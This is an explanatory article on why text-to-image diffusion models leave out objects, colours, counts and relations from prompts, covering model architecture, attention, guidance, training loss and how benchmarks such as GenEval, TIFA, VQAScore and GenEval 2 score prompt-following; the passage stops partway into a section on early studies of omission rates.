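# Why text-to-image diffusion models leave out parts of the prompt

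## How a prompt becomes an image, and how parts of it get lost

A text-to-image diffusion model is a set of neural networks that turns a written description, called the prompt, into an image. It starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until an image remains. Stable Diffusion made these models widely available in 2022, and the best newer ones can produce photorealistic scenes and whole slides of legible text. But they still leave out parts of the prompt, such as an object or a colour, and sometimes a number or a position.

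Omissions increase quickly as a prompt names more objects. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026) tested FLUX.1-dev, a widely used model from Black Forest Labs, on prompts that named two to six objects. Its score, on a scale where 1 means that every image was right, fell from 0.81 for two objects to 0.18 for six. If each object had a 90% chance of appearing, independently of the others, the score would be 0.81 for two objects but 0.53 for six. The steeper drop suggests that either the objects interfere with each other or crowded prompts are harder for some other reason. Newer models still have this problem. Alibaba's Qwen team writes in its *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) that prompts with several entities or spatial constraints "frequently lead to concept omission".

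Following the prompt "a red cube and a blue sphere on a wooden table" through a generator shows where a word can be lost.

### From words to vectors

Most current generators have three parts (*Rewriting Without a Rewriter*, 2026). A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, a denoiser generates the image, and an autoencoder translates between pixels and the latent, a much smaller grid of numbers in which the denoiser works. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced this arrangement in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) because denoising full-size images took too much computing time.

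The text encoder runs first. A tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The eleven words here are all common, so each will usually become one token, with a marker or two added. The encoder then outputs one vector per token, and these vectors form the rows of a table *c* = *E*(*p*), where *p* is the prompt. Each row depends on the surrounding words as well as its own, so the row for "cube" should carry some trace of "red", and the row for "sphere" some trace of "blue". Encoders differ in how well they do this, in their maximum prompt length, and in which words can influence which.

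Stable Diffusion 3, described in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), encodes prompts with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and the language model T5. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) says the Qwen team chose a vision-language model with seven billion parameters because its language and image spaces are already aligned. Qwen-Image also wraps every prompt in a fixed instruction to describe the objects' colour, quantity, shape and spatial relationships, presumably so that those details end up in the vectors.

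Rombach and colleagues trained the text encoder together with the denoiser. Esser and colleagues and the Qwen team froze theirs, so training never corrects the encoder for errors in the picture. If the encoder turns "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" into nearly identical tables of vectors, the denoiser has very little information to tell them apart.

Some models add a second route for the text. According to *SHIFT* (2026), FLUX.1 also receives a single pooled vector for the whole prompt, which adjusts the calculations inside every block. Esser and colleagues also use a pooled vector and note that it keeps only coarse information. For the cube and the sphere, it might capture "coloured shapes on a table", while the details have to come through the token vectors.

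### From noise to an image

In Esser and colleagues' design, the autoencoder shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of eight, so an image of 1024 × 1024 pixels becomes a 128 × 128 grid with 16 numbers in each cell. The denoiser groups the cells into 2 × 2 patches and handles each patch as one image token. That makes 4,096 image tokens, compared with eleven words in the prompt.

Generation begins with a latent full of random noise. The seed fixes that noise, and one seed may give both objects where another gives only the cube. Current models learn to remove the noise by flow matching: mix a clean latent $x_0$ with noise $\epsilon$ along a straight line,

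$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon,$$

and train the network to predict the velocity $\epsilon - x_0$ along that line. To make a picture, the sampler starts at $t = 1$, pure noise, and walks back to $t = 0$ in small steps:

$$x_{t-\Delta t} = x_t - \Delta t \cdot v_\theta(x_t, t, c).$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the denoiser's prediction, and $c$ is the table of text vectors. Baek and colleagues used 30 steps. Qwen-Image-2.0 takes 40, and the Qwen team also trained a fast version that takes four. The first Stable Diffusion models predicted the noise itself and followed a curved path, but they used much the same loop.

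Because the path is straight, the formula $x_t - t \cdot v_\theta$ estimates the finished latent from any point along it, so researchers can preview the final image during generation. These previews show that objects appear one after another, and fairly early. When Baek and colleagues used the prompt "a photo of a car and a book", the book began to show at the fourth step and the car at the fifth.

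After the last step, the decoder, the second half of the autoencoder, turns the latent into pixels in a single pass. A poor decoder can smear small lettering, but even a good one cannot restore a sphere that is missing from the latent, because the decoder never receives the prompt.

### How the picture reads the prompt

The token vectors act on the picture through attention layers, which occur throughout the denoiser. Each one computes

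$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

*Q*, *K* and *V* are tables of vectors called queries, keys and values. The layer computes them by multiplying its inputs by learned matrices, and *d* is the number of entries in each query or key. In cross-attention, which Rombach and colleagues used, the queries come from the image latent and the keys and values come from the text vectors.

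For each image patch, the layer multiplies the patch's query with the key of every token, which gives one score per token, and divides the scores by $\sqrt{d}$ to keep them in a reasonable range. The softmax exponentiates the scores and rescales them to add up to 1. The layer then mixes the value vectors in those proportions and feeds the mixture back into the patch. In an invented example, a patch scores 2 against "cube", 1 against "sphere" and 0 against the other nine words. It then gets 39% of its text input from "cube", 14% from "sphere" and about 5% from each of the rest.

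The weights for each patch must add up to 1, but there is no required total for the weight a word receives across all patches. "Sphere" can therefore receive negligible weight from every patch in the picture. This is the simplest way attention could lose an object, and it is why researchers so often examine maps of these weights when an object is missing.

In cross-attention, information flows only from the text to the image patches, and the text vectors stay the same at every step. Esser and colleagues judged this "not ideal" and built the multimodal diffusion transformer, or MM-DiT, which uses joint attention. Each layer computes queries, keys and values for the text tokens with one set of weights and for the image tokens with another. It then joins the two sequences and, as *RefDiT* (2026) describes, runs a single attention operation over the result. *Seg4Diff* (2025) divides this attention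 into four kinds: image to image, image to text, text to image, and text to text. The vector for "sphere" therefore changes as the picture develops, and Baek and colleagues found that such vectors carry information about whether their object has appeared yet.

Esser and colleagues trained several designs on the same dataset, and MM-DiT beat the version with cross-attention on validation loss and on automatic scores for image quality and text match. Words still compete for weight in MM-DiT's joint attention, where each patch divides its weight among the words and 4,096 image tokens.

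The model also repeats this calculation many times. FLUX.1 has some blocks that keep separate weights for text and image and others, 38 according to *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025), that use the same weights for both. Baek and colleagues count 1,368 attention heads in FLUX.1-dev, each a parallel copy of the formula with its own matrices. Over 30 steps, that comes to about 41,000 attention operations, and a word can have a strong effect in some of them and almost none in others.

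### Turning up the prompt

Most systems also exaggerate the effect of the prompt. The standard method comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, the developers randomly replace some captions with an empty one (10% of them for Qwen-Image-2.0), so that a single network learns to predict both with and without text. During generation the sampler asks for both predictions and combines them:

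$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z).$$

Here *z* is the noisy latent, *c* the text and *w* the strength of guidance. Flow-matching models combine velocities in the same way. Software usually shows the user 1 + *w* as the "guidance scale". *Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022) explains that at 0 the prompt has no effect, at 1 the sampler uses the plain prediction with text, and above 1 it pushes the image away from what the network would draw without any text. Baek and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at its default scale of 7.0. Guidance requires a second run of the network at each step, and Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance improves image quality but reduces variety.

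Guidance works on the prompt as a whole. It magnifies the difference between the predictions made with and without the text, so if the prediction with text contains no trace of a sphere, the difference contains none either. Raising the guidance scale may then only make the cube redder.

### The kinds of failure

The same prompt can go wrong in at least seven ways.

| Failure | What happens | With the cube and the sphere |
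|---|---|---|
| Object omission | An object named in the prompt does not appear | A red cube sits alone on the table |
| Attribute neglect | The object appears without a colour, shape, material or other property the prompt gave it | The sphere is grey |
| Misbinding | An attribute from the prompt appears on the wrong object | The cube is blue and the sphere is red |
| Blending | Two requested objects merge into one hybrid | One rounded block, part red and part blue |
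| Wrong count | The number of objects differs from the prompt | Two blue spheres |
| Wrong relation | The objects are right but their arrangement is wrong | The sphere lies on the floor beside the table |
| Over-realization | Something the prompt mentions but does not ask to see appears anyway | The user adds "and no lamp", and a lamp appears |

These categories overlap. If the cube and the sphere both come out red, the sphere has lost its own colour and taken the cube's, which is both attribute neglect and misbinding. One observer may record a hybrid block as blending, while another records it as a missing sphere. Terms also differ between papers. Baek and colleagues use "concept omission" to cover both object omission and attribute neglect.

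The distinctions are still useful, because a model can be good at one thing and bad at another. In 2024 Esser and colleagues tested their largest model on GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts built from templates. It scored 0.94 on prompts with two objects, 0.60 on giving each of two objects its own colour, and 0.33 on position, which it got wrong two times out of three. Stable Diffusion 1.5, from about two years earlier, had scored 0.38, 0.06 and 0.04. The high two-object score doesn't mean that models can handle longer lists of objects, since FLUX.1-dev later did poorly with six.

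### What the training loss measures

It may seem odd that a network trained on huge numbers of captioned pictures should skip a word as plain as "sphere". The loss, the number that training pushes down, explains part of it. For Qwen-Image it is a plain squared error, which in the notation used above reads

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(x_t, t, c) - (\epsilon - x_0) \big\|^2.$$

The text enters the loss only as the input *c*, and the target comes from a real image and some noise. No term counts spheres or compares colours with the caption. Rombach and colleagues' loss has the same form.

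A network can reduce this error greatly while making little use of any particular word. The error is averaged over the latent, so a sphere that fills 3% of the picture contributes roughly 3% of the terms. When the noise is light, the sphere is still visible in the noisy training image, and the network can restore it without using the caption. The word "sphere" matters mainly when the noise is heavy. This kind of training also never produces a finished picture that could be checked for missing objects, because it only adds noise to a real image and grades one prediction.

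The loss still rewards a network for using the text. When noise hides the sphere, a network that uses the word will predict better than one that does not. A network that minimised the loss perfectly would reproduce the distribution of training images for each caption, so it would follow prompts as faithfully as those images match their captions. Esser and colleagues found that lower validation loss correlated closely with better scores on prompt-following benchmarks and with human preference. The loss therefore trains networks to follow prompts, but only indirectly, and its effect is probably weakest for small objects and rare combinations. Direct training to follow prompts, if there is any, comes later. For example, after the main training of Qwen-Image-2.0, the developers added a reward model that penalises images which omit or contradict something in the prompt.

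### Open models and closed products

This account covers models whose workings outsiders can inspect, though some are more open than others. The Qwen team released Qwen-Image's weights and a report on its architecture, data pipeline and loss. Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion 3.5, an MM-DiT that follows the design of Esser and colleagues. Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1-dev with the code to run it but, as *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) points out, did not release the training data, schedule or settings. People worked out the architecture from the code, but any explanation that blames a failure of FLUX on its training data relies on guesses about that data.

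It is less clear whether the best-known products use diffusion. In a safety document on image generation in GPT-4o, the first of its GPT Image models, OpenAI (2025) described the generator as autoregressive, meaning that it produces an image piece by piece, much as a language model produces words. OpenAI contrasted it with DALL·E, its earlier diffusion model. Yet a sample picture that OpenAI published shows a whiteboard with the line "tokens -> [transformer] -> [diffusion] -> pixels", which suggests a mixed design but does not confirm one. The newsletter Interconnects reported a similar guess, that the model makes an autoregressive first pass and a diffusion model then finishes the picture.

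Later releases have not clarified the architecture. OpenAI declined to say whether ChatGPT Images 2.0 uses diffusion, autoregression or both, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that adds reasoning, web search and other tools around the image generator, so the text that reaches the image network may be quite different from the prompt the user typed. The section on data and training in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* does not mention architecture. Google offers Nano Banana, the image generator in its Gemini family, as a service, and outsiders cannot examine its weights.

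Anyone can count the missing spheres in a closed product's pictures, but finding out why they are missing requires access to the model's internals. A researcher has to hold the starting noise fixed, read the attention weights, or overwrite the vector for "sphere" and see what changes. Baek and colleagues could alter the internal vectors of FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but nobody outside OpenAI or Google can do the same to GPT Image or Nano Banana. Evidence about causes therefore comes almost entirely from open models. If GPT Image does end in a diffusion stage, some of that evidence may apply to it, but an autoregressive generator could also lose the sphere before diffusion begins.

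## How prompt-following is tested and scored

Comparing image models takes thousands of images, too many to check easily by hand, so researchers usually use an automatic system, called a judge, to decide whether each image matches its prompt. Judges work in different ways and make different mistakes, so a published score depends on the judge as well as the image model.

Suppose that a model receives the prompt "a red cube and a blue sphere on a wooden table" and draws a red cube and a red sphere on a wooden table. Only the colour of the sphere is wrong. The main scoring methods give this one picture anything from a complete fail to a fairly good mark. (The similarities and probabilities for it below are invented, but the procedures are real.)

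### One number for the whole picture

The cheapest common method comes from Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, who designed it for judging captions. Other researchers then applied it to generated images. It uses CLIP, the same kind of network that Stable Diffusion 3 uses to encode prompts. CLIP turns the picture into one vector, *v*, and the prompt into another, *c*, and the score depends on the angle between them:

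$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(v, c),\, 0).$$

If the cosine is 0.31, the picture with two red shapes scores 0.775. A correct picture might score 0.80. The lower score doesn't reveal that the sphere is the problem, and there is no natural pass mark. Swapped colours are even harder to detect. A picture of a blue cube and a red sphere can be described with the same words as the correct picture, and CLIP represents the whole scene as one vector, so the two pictures may get almost the same score. If the prompt had ended with "and no lamp", a picture with a lamp might even score higher than one without.

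### Detectors and boxes

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), the benchmark that Esser and colleagues used, replaces the single similarity score with a series of checks. Its 553 prompts, built from templates, cover six tasks: one object, two objects, a specified number of objects from two to four, one object in a given colour, two objects in a given relative position, and two objects each in a given colour. All the objects come from the 80 classes in COCO, a large set of labelled photographs.

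COCO has no cubes or spheres, and the templates have no room for a third object or a material, so the example becomes "a photo of a red suitcase and a blue sports ball", without the wooden table. Suppose the ball again comes out red. Mask2Former, an object detector trained on COCO photographs, first outlines every object it recognises with a confidence above 0.3. For counting prompts the threshold is 0.9, because the detector tended to report too many objects. Here it finds the suitcase and the ball. The program then crops the picture around each object, paints the background grey, and uses CLIP to choose between captions such as "a photo of a red sports ball" and "a photo of a blue sports ball". CLIP selects the red caption, so the picture fails, and the program reports which object had the wrong colour. For positions, the program compares the centres of the two objects' boxes and requires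 a minimum distance between them.

One wrong element fails the whole image. The overall score is the average of the six task scores.

To check GenEval, Ghosh and colleagues collected 6,000 human annotations on 1,200 images. GenEval agreed with the annotators 83% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. CLIPScore reached 80%, though only with a pass mark tuned separately for each task. GenEval's lead was much larger on counting, at 22 points, but CLIPScore did slightly better on single objects and single colours.

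GenEval's rules are unreliable for some images. Ghosh and colleagues found that holes in an object can cause errors in the colour check, because the background shows through, and that the detector performs poorly on clip art and overlapping objects of the same kind. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, add the example of a suitcase under a table, where the two bounding boxes overlap so much that a correct picture would probably fail.

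*T2I-CompBench* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) combines several scoring methods. For colours, shapes and textures, a model that answers questions about pictures gives the probability of "yes" for "a red cube?" and "a blue sphere?" separately, and the benchmark multiplies the two. An image with 0.95 for the cube and 0.10 for the sphere scores 0.095. The benchmark uses an object detector for spatial relations and CLIPScore for other relations, such as one person talking to another, so the scores for those other relations have all of CLIPScore's weaknesses. Some of the prompts are also hard for anyone to check, such as one quoted by Kamath and colleagues about a wine whose flavours "tantalized the palate".

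### Asking questions about the picture

Most later judges use visual question answering (VQA), in which a model receives an image and a question and replies in words. *TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to split the prompt into questions with known answers, such as "Is there a cube?" (yes) and "What colour is the sphere?" (blue). The VQA model answers them from the picture, and the score is the share of its answers that match the known ones. With seven questions, one each for the three objects, the two colours, the material and the relation, the example gets 6/7, or 0.86.

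This result is more informative than CLIPScore's because the failed question identifies the fault. But 0.86 is a high score for an incorrect picture, and the method depends on the language model generating questions about everything in the prompt, which Kamath and colleagues say becomes a problem as prompts get more complex. TIFA can also include questions that make no sense for the image. If the sphere is missing, "What colour is the sphere?" has no right answer, but the VQA model may still answer "blue".

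*Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) dealt with the last problem by arranging the questions in a graph, so that "Is the sphere blue?" depends on "Is there a sphere?". If the answer to the second question is no, every question about the sphere's attributes also counts as failed.

VQAScore goes back to a single question. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, put the entire prompt into it:

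$$P(\text{“Yes”} \mid \text{image},\ \text{“Does this image show \{prompt\}?”})$$

The score is the probability that the model gives to the answer "Yes", perhaps 0.3 for the example. This method does not need a language model to write questions, so no question can be left out, and the probability keeps some of the judge's uncertainty. As with CLIPScore, though, the score does not identify the error. Lin, Pathak and colleagues also released GenAI-Bench, which has more than 15,000 human ratings and 1,600 prompts that cover comparisons and logic as well as objects and attributes.

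In *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (2024), Saxon and colleagues tested whether question-based methods are more accurate than CLIPScore, which takes less computation. For each prompt, their benchmark, T2IScoreScore, has images with increasing numbers of errors. They checked whether each metric ranked the images correctly and distinguished between error levels. TIFA, Davidsonian Scene Graph and other methods based on vision-language models did not significantly outperform CLIPScore, particularly on errors that image models had made naturally. VQA models have improved a lot since then. Kamath and colleagues found in 2025 that newer ones usually agree better with people, but they did not include CLIPScore in that comparison, so their study doesn't show whether the 2024 result still holds.

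### How GenEval went out of date

GenEval became one of the most common tests of image models, and papers often used it to report gains of two or three points over earlier models. In December 2025 Kamath and colleagues published an audit of its judge. They ran eight models released between 2022 and 2025, generating one image per model for each of the 553 prompts. For six of the models they also generated images from rewritten prompts, which describe the same scene in more detail. Three people judged each image against the original prompt, and the majority decided. They made 23,226 annotations across the 14 sets of images.

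| Model | GenEval score | Human score | GenEval score, rewritten prompts | Human score, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 79.2 | 85.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 92.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
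| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 96.7 |

The automatic judge scored Stable Diffusion 2.1 slightly higher than people did, but it scored Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the first of Google's Nano Banana models, 17.7 points lower than people did. These errors also change the ranking. Without rewriting, Gemini ranks below both Bagel and Qwen-Image on GenEval, while people rank it first.

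Kamath and colleagues use the term "benchmark drift" for the problem that generated pictures have changed while the detector that scores them has stayed the same. The detector was trained on COCO, where photographs of dining tables usually show them from above, with chairs or people around them. When Bagel generated a dining table, the detector labelled it a bench. When Bagel correctly generated a toothbrush above a bus, the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird, probably because objects in the sky in COCO are often birds, while toothbrushes are usually in bathrooms or hands.

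The human scores also depend on rules. Annotators could accept an object as "above" another either in the scene or on the flat picture, while GenEval only compares bounding boxes. The annotators' looser definition of position may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it, because the detector often failed to recognise objects at all.

Mun, Cho and Ok (2026), in *EPIC*, found the same problem with newer images. The EPIC system checks and corrects pictures from FLUX.2-klein-9B, a recent model from Black Forest Labs. Mun and colleagues had GPT-5.5 recheck the 227 EPIC images that GenEval had failed. It judged 190 of them (84%) to be correct, including all 16 failures on prompts for two objects. GenEval's reasons included "carrot not found" for a blue carrot and "teddy bear not found" for a black teddy bear. Accepting all of GPT-5.5's verdicts would raise EPIC's GenEval score from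 90% to about 98%. However, the second judge was also a model, and it did not check the images GenEval had passed, so wrong passes would have gone unnoticed.

Human raters gave the four newest models in the 2025 audit GenEval scores between 94.8% and 96.7% with rewritten prompts. GenEval therefore has almost no room to measure further progress, even if its scoring were perfect. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) includes results on older benchmarks such as GenEval only "for historical continuity" and comparison with earlier work.

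### GenEval 2 and Soft-TIFA

Kamath and colleagues built GenEval 2 as a harder replacement. It measures a prompt's difficulty by its number of atoms. An atom is one checkable object, attribute, count or relation. "Three pink pigs" has three atoms, and the cube-and-sphere prompt has seven (red, cube, blue, sphere, on, wooden and table).

The benchmark has 800 prompts, 100 at each length from 3 to 10 atoms. Templates combine 40 objects (half from outside COCO), 18 colours, patterns and materials, counts from two to seven, and nine relations, including "behind" and verbs such as "chasing". The combinations are mostly random, so few are likely to be common in training data. One ten-atom prompt is "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants". No prompt names more than three kinds of object.

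The judge, Soft-TIFA, combines TIFA's separate questions with VQAScore's probabilities. Because the prompts come from templates, the questions can too, and no atom goes unchecked. For each atom *i*, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B looks at the picture and gives a probability $p_i$ to the correct answer. Soft-TIFA then averages the *N* probabilities in two ways:

$$\text{AM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i, \qquad \text{GM} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\Big)^{1/N}.$$

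The arithmetic mean (AM) estimates the share of atoms that are correct. The geometric mean (GM) is supposed to estimate prompt-level accuracy, the share of images in which every atom is correct, because one low probability lowers the whole product.

In the example, suppose the judge gives 0.99 to six atoms and 0.01 to "blue". The arithmetic mean is 0.85 and the geometric mean is 0.51. A person who grades the picture as all or nothing would give it 0. The geometric mean comes close to 0 only when the judge gives one atom a score extremely close to 0, or gives several atoms low scores. A single error also lowers it less as prompts get longer. With one atom at 0.01 and the rest at 1, the geometric mean is 0.22 for three atoms but 0.63 for ten.

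This probably helps to explain why Soft-TIFA's prompt-level scores are higher than human scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 44.6 on Soft-TIFA and 31.0 with people, while FLUX.1-dev scored 21.1 and 15.3. The arithmetic mean was much closer to the corresponding human scores, at 82.8 against 84.4 for Gemini and 67.1 against 67.0 for FLUX.1-dev.

With Qwen3-VL as the judge, Soft-TIFA tells correct images from incorrect ones better than VQAScore or TIFA does. Kamath and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that a metric scores a randomly chosen correct image above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 50%. Soft-TIFA's geometric mean reached 94.5%, VQAScore 92.4% and TIFA 91.6%. Soft-TIFA's lead over VQAScore was under one point on the original prompts and about four points on the rewritten ones. With GPT-4o as the judge, VQAScore led by 91.2% to 90.6%.

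The stronger argument for Soft-TIFA is that it seems to stay reliable for longer than VQAScore. Kamath and colleagues repeated the test with three generations of Qwen judges, from August 2024 to September 2025. On images from models newer than the judge, VQAScore agreed less and less with people, while Soft-TIFA's agreement declined less. They suggest that simple questions about single atoms are easier to answer when the style of the images changes, but warn that Soft-TIFA could drift over a longer period.

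Soft-TIFA is already weak at scoring verbs. People judged that the four newest models got 65% of relations such as "chasing" right, but Soft-TIFA gave them 31%.

### What people found in the images

For a subset of GenEval 2, annotators checked the images against each prompt atom by atom. Gemini and Qwen-Image both drew 99% of the requested objects, and FLUX.1-dev drew 88%. Attributes were harder, with Gemini getting 91% right, Qwen-Image 86% and FLUX.1-dev 68%. Many of the attribute errors came from prompts that gave different attributes to different objects. Gemini and Qwen-Image both got only 70% of counts right. For positions, Gemini got 70% right, Qwen-Image 60% and FLUX.1-dev 37%.

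Models can still leave out objects despite the 99%. GenEval 2's prompts name at most three kinds of object, and the benchmark counts six flamingos instead of seven as a wrong number, not as a missing flamingo. Baek and colleagues saw FLUX.1-dev fail most often with five or six different objects, which GenEval 2 never asks for.

As with lists of objects, errors compound over a whole prompt. If accuracy is 90% per atom and errors are independent, a 3-atom prompt succeeds $0.9^3$ = 73% of the time, and a 10-atom prompt $0.9^{10}$ = 35% of the time. The next table compares predictions calculated this way with the human results for the original prompts. The third column shows the success rates independence would predict for Gemini, based on its atom-level accuracy of 84.4%.

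| Atoms in the prompt | Predicted at 90% per atom | Predicted at 84.4% per atom | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Qwen-Image | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 60% | 58% | 58% | 48% |
| 4 | 66% | 51% | 58% | 46% | 28% |
| 5 | 59% | 43% | 42% | 40% | 16% |
| 6 | 53% | 36% | 36% | 34% | 26% |
| 7 | 48% | 31% | 18% | 10% | 4% |
| 8 | 43% | 26% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 9 | 39% | 22% | 12% | 4% | 0% |
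| 10 | 35% | 18% | 4% | 2% | 0% |

For prompts with up to six atoms, Gemini's results are close to what independent errors would produce. For longer prompts they are lower, and at ten atoms Gemini got 4% of prompts right, whereas independent errors would give 18%. Atoms may interfere with one another, but longer prompts may also contain more counts and relations, which are harder than objects and colours and would lower the results on their own. Each percentage also comes from a fairly small number of images, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

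Across all prompt lengths, Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts had the highest prompt-level accuracy in the study, at 35.8%. Gemini reached 32.3% with rewriting and 31.0% without. The same models had scored about 95% and 97% on the original GenEval with rewriting, so most of the difference comes from the content of the prompts.

### Scores of newer models

Later papers report GenEval 2 scores from Soft-TIFA rather than from human raters. The scores below are geometric means for single images generated from the original prompts.

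| Model | Soft-TIFA GM | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 17.6 | Lin, Cai and colleagues |
| FLUX.1-dev | 17.9 | Lin, Cai and colleagues |
| FLUX.1-dev | 21.1 | Kamath and colleagues |
| Z-Image | 30.6 | Lin, Cai and colleagues |
| Qwen-Image-2512 (240 prompts) | 31.3 | Mun and colleagues |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 34.1 | Lin, Cai and colleagues |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 34.2 | Mun and colleagues |
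| FLUX.2-dev | 42.1 | Mun and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 44.6 | Kamath and colleagues |

The two figures for FLUX.1-dev differ by about three points, so small gaps between papers are weak evidence of a real difference. Scores also vary by chance. When Mun and colleagues ran FLUX.2-klein-9B with five seeds on 240 prompts, the standard deviation was 1.9 points. FLUX.2-dev is clearly ahead of FLUX.1-dev, by more than 20 points. Soft-TIFA scored the four newest models in the 2025 study 6 to 14 points higher than people did, so human graders might put FLUX.2-dev's prompt-level accuracy at around 30%.

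Rewriting the prompts changes these scores a great deal. In *PE-OPSD*, Lin, Cai and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol expand the prompts for Z-Image-Turbo, and the image model's score rose from 34.1 to 47.9. EPIC, which may run the image models up to 32 times per prompt, reached 71.5. Readers can therefore learn little from a score unless they know what text the model received and how many attempts it had.

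The choice of judge may also favour some systems. EPIC uses a larger model from the same Qwen3-VL family as Soft-TIFA's judge, so the two could share blind spots. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a Qwen3-VL model to guide training, so it added a judge from another family, InternVL3.5, to rule out a similar bias. The risk is greatest when developers train an image model directly against a judge.

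Most of the evidence for the newest closed models comes from other benchmarks. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) covers 18 models, including GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana Pro, with 1,000 prompts and a judge that gives each image 56 scores. FineGRAIN tests for specific types of failure, and *GenOlympiad* (2026) tests models as recent as GPT-Image 2.5 near the limits of their abilities.

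## How often models fail, and on which prompts

Some of the first systematic tests of prompt-following relied entirely on human judges. In 2022, researchers wrote awkward prompts for DALL-E 2, OpenAI's diffusion model at the time, and people checked the pictures.

### DALL-E 2 in 2022

In the earliest of these tests, *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) wrote fourteen prompts to probe suspected weaknesses and generated ten images for each. Five of the prompts produced at least one fully correct image, but none produced ten correct images.

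Marcus and colleagues found that when a prompt named only two or three objects, nearly every DALL-E 2 picture contained all of them. A requested feature also usually appeared somewhere, though not always on the right object. The model did much worse on relations between objects. One prompt described a donkey and an octopus holding two ends of a rope while a cat jumped over it. All ten pictures had a donkey, a cat, a rope and some many-legged creature, but none got more than one of the relations right. The model also sometimes left objects out of odder scenes. When the prompt asked for a tomato on top of a pumpkin on a kitchen stool, only two of the ten pictures showed both the tomato and the pumpkin.

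In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, Conwell and Ullman (2022) ran a much larger test, in which 169 online participants judged the images. They chose 15 relations, eight physical (such as "in", "under" and "tied to") and seven involving an agent (such as "pushing" and "helping"). For each relation they made five prompts by drawing pairs at random from 12 entities, including a teacup, a knife, a robot and an iguana. They kept the first 18 images for each of the 75 prompts, or 1,350 in all. Each participant saw ten prompts, each above a grid of 18 images, and selected every image that matched.

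On average, participants accepted an image 22% of the time, with 28% for relations involving an agent and 17% for physical ones. "Touching" had the highest rate, at 42%, but its prompts varied widely, with 87% for "a child touching a bowl" and 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". Conwell and Ullman suspect that a child and a bowl tend to touch in training pictures, so the model can get that prompt right without using the word "touching". They also suspect that participants were generous with vague relations such as "helping", since almost any picture of two robots close together could count.

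Leivada, Murphy and Marcus (2022) tested eight grammatical constructions, with five prompts or pairs of prompts for each. The results in their appendix average about 30% correct. The averages by construction are 50% for ambiguous sentences (where either reading counted as correct), 45% for comparisons, 40% for pronouns such as "him" and "himself", about a third for word order, 25% each for negation and for sentences with words left out, 20% for clauses joined by "and", and 5% for passives.

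Passive sentences are the clearest case of omission in these early tests. "The jar was broken by the man" produced no man, and only one image across four such prompts showed the person. But the samples are tiny, often four images per prompt, and a single prompt can change an average a lot. The 20% average for "and" comes from one prompt with a perfect score and four with zero.

DALL-E 3, the next model in the series, did much better on simple relations. *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (Fu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reused Conwell and Ullman's 75 prompts, with 25 reworded to satisfy OpenAI's content policy. Agreement rose for every relation, and for "in", "on" and "near" it went from under 40% to over 80%. When Fu and colleagues reversed 30 prompts, so that, for example, a rabbit chased a tiger, agreement fell, especially for "on", "in" and "chasing".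 Agreement was also fairly low for most combinations of two relations, such as "a spoon tied to a box, with the box near a cylinder".

Fu and colleagues think the reversed prompts fail because such scenes are rare in the training data. Their check supports this only weakly. They used a language model to estimate how likely each sentence was, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.09 with people's agreement.

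### One, two and three objects

People also rejected images that had the right objects in the wrong arrangement, so these ratings don't measure how often an object is missing. Chang, Li and colleagues (2024) counted missing objects directly in *Repairing Catastrophic-Neglect in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Attention-Guided Feature Enhancement*. They had GPT-3.5 combine the 80 object classes of COCO into 3,160 prompts with two objects and another 3,160 with three. (Eighty objects form 3,160 pairs, so the two-object set probably contains each pair once.) They then generated images with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and checked them by hand. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

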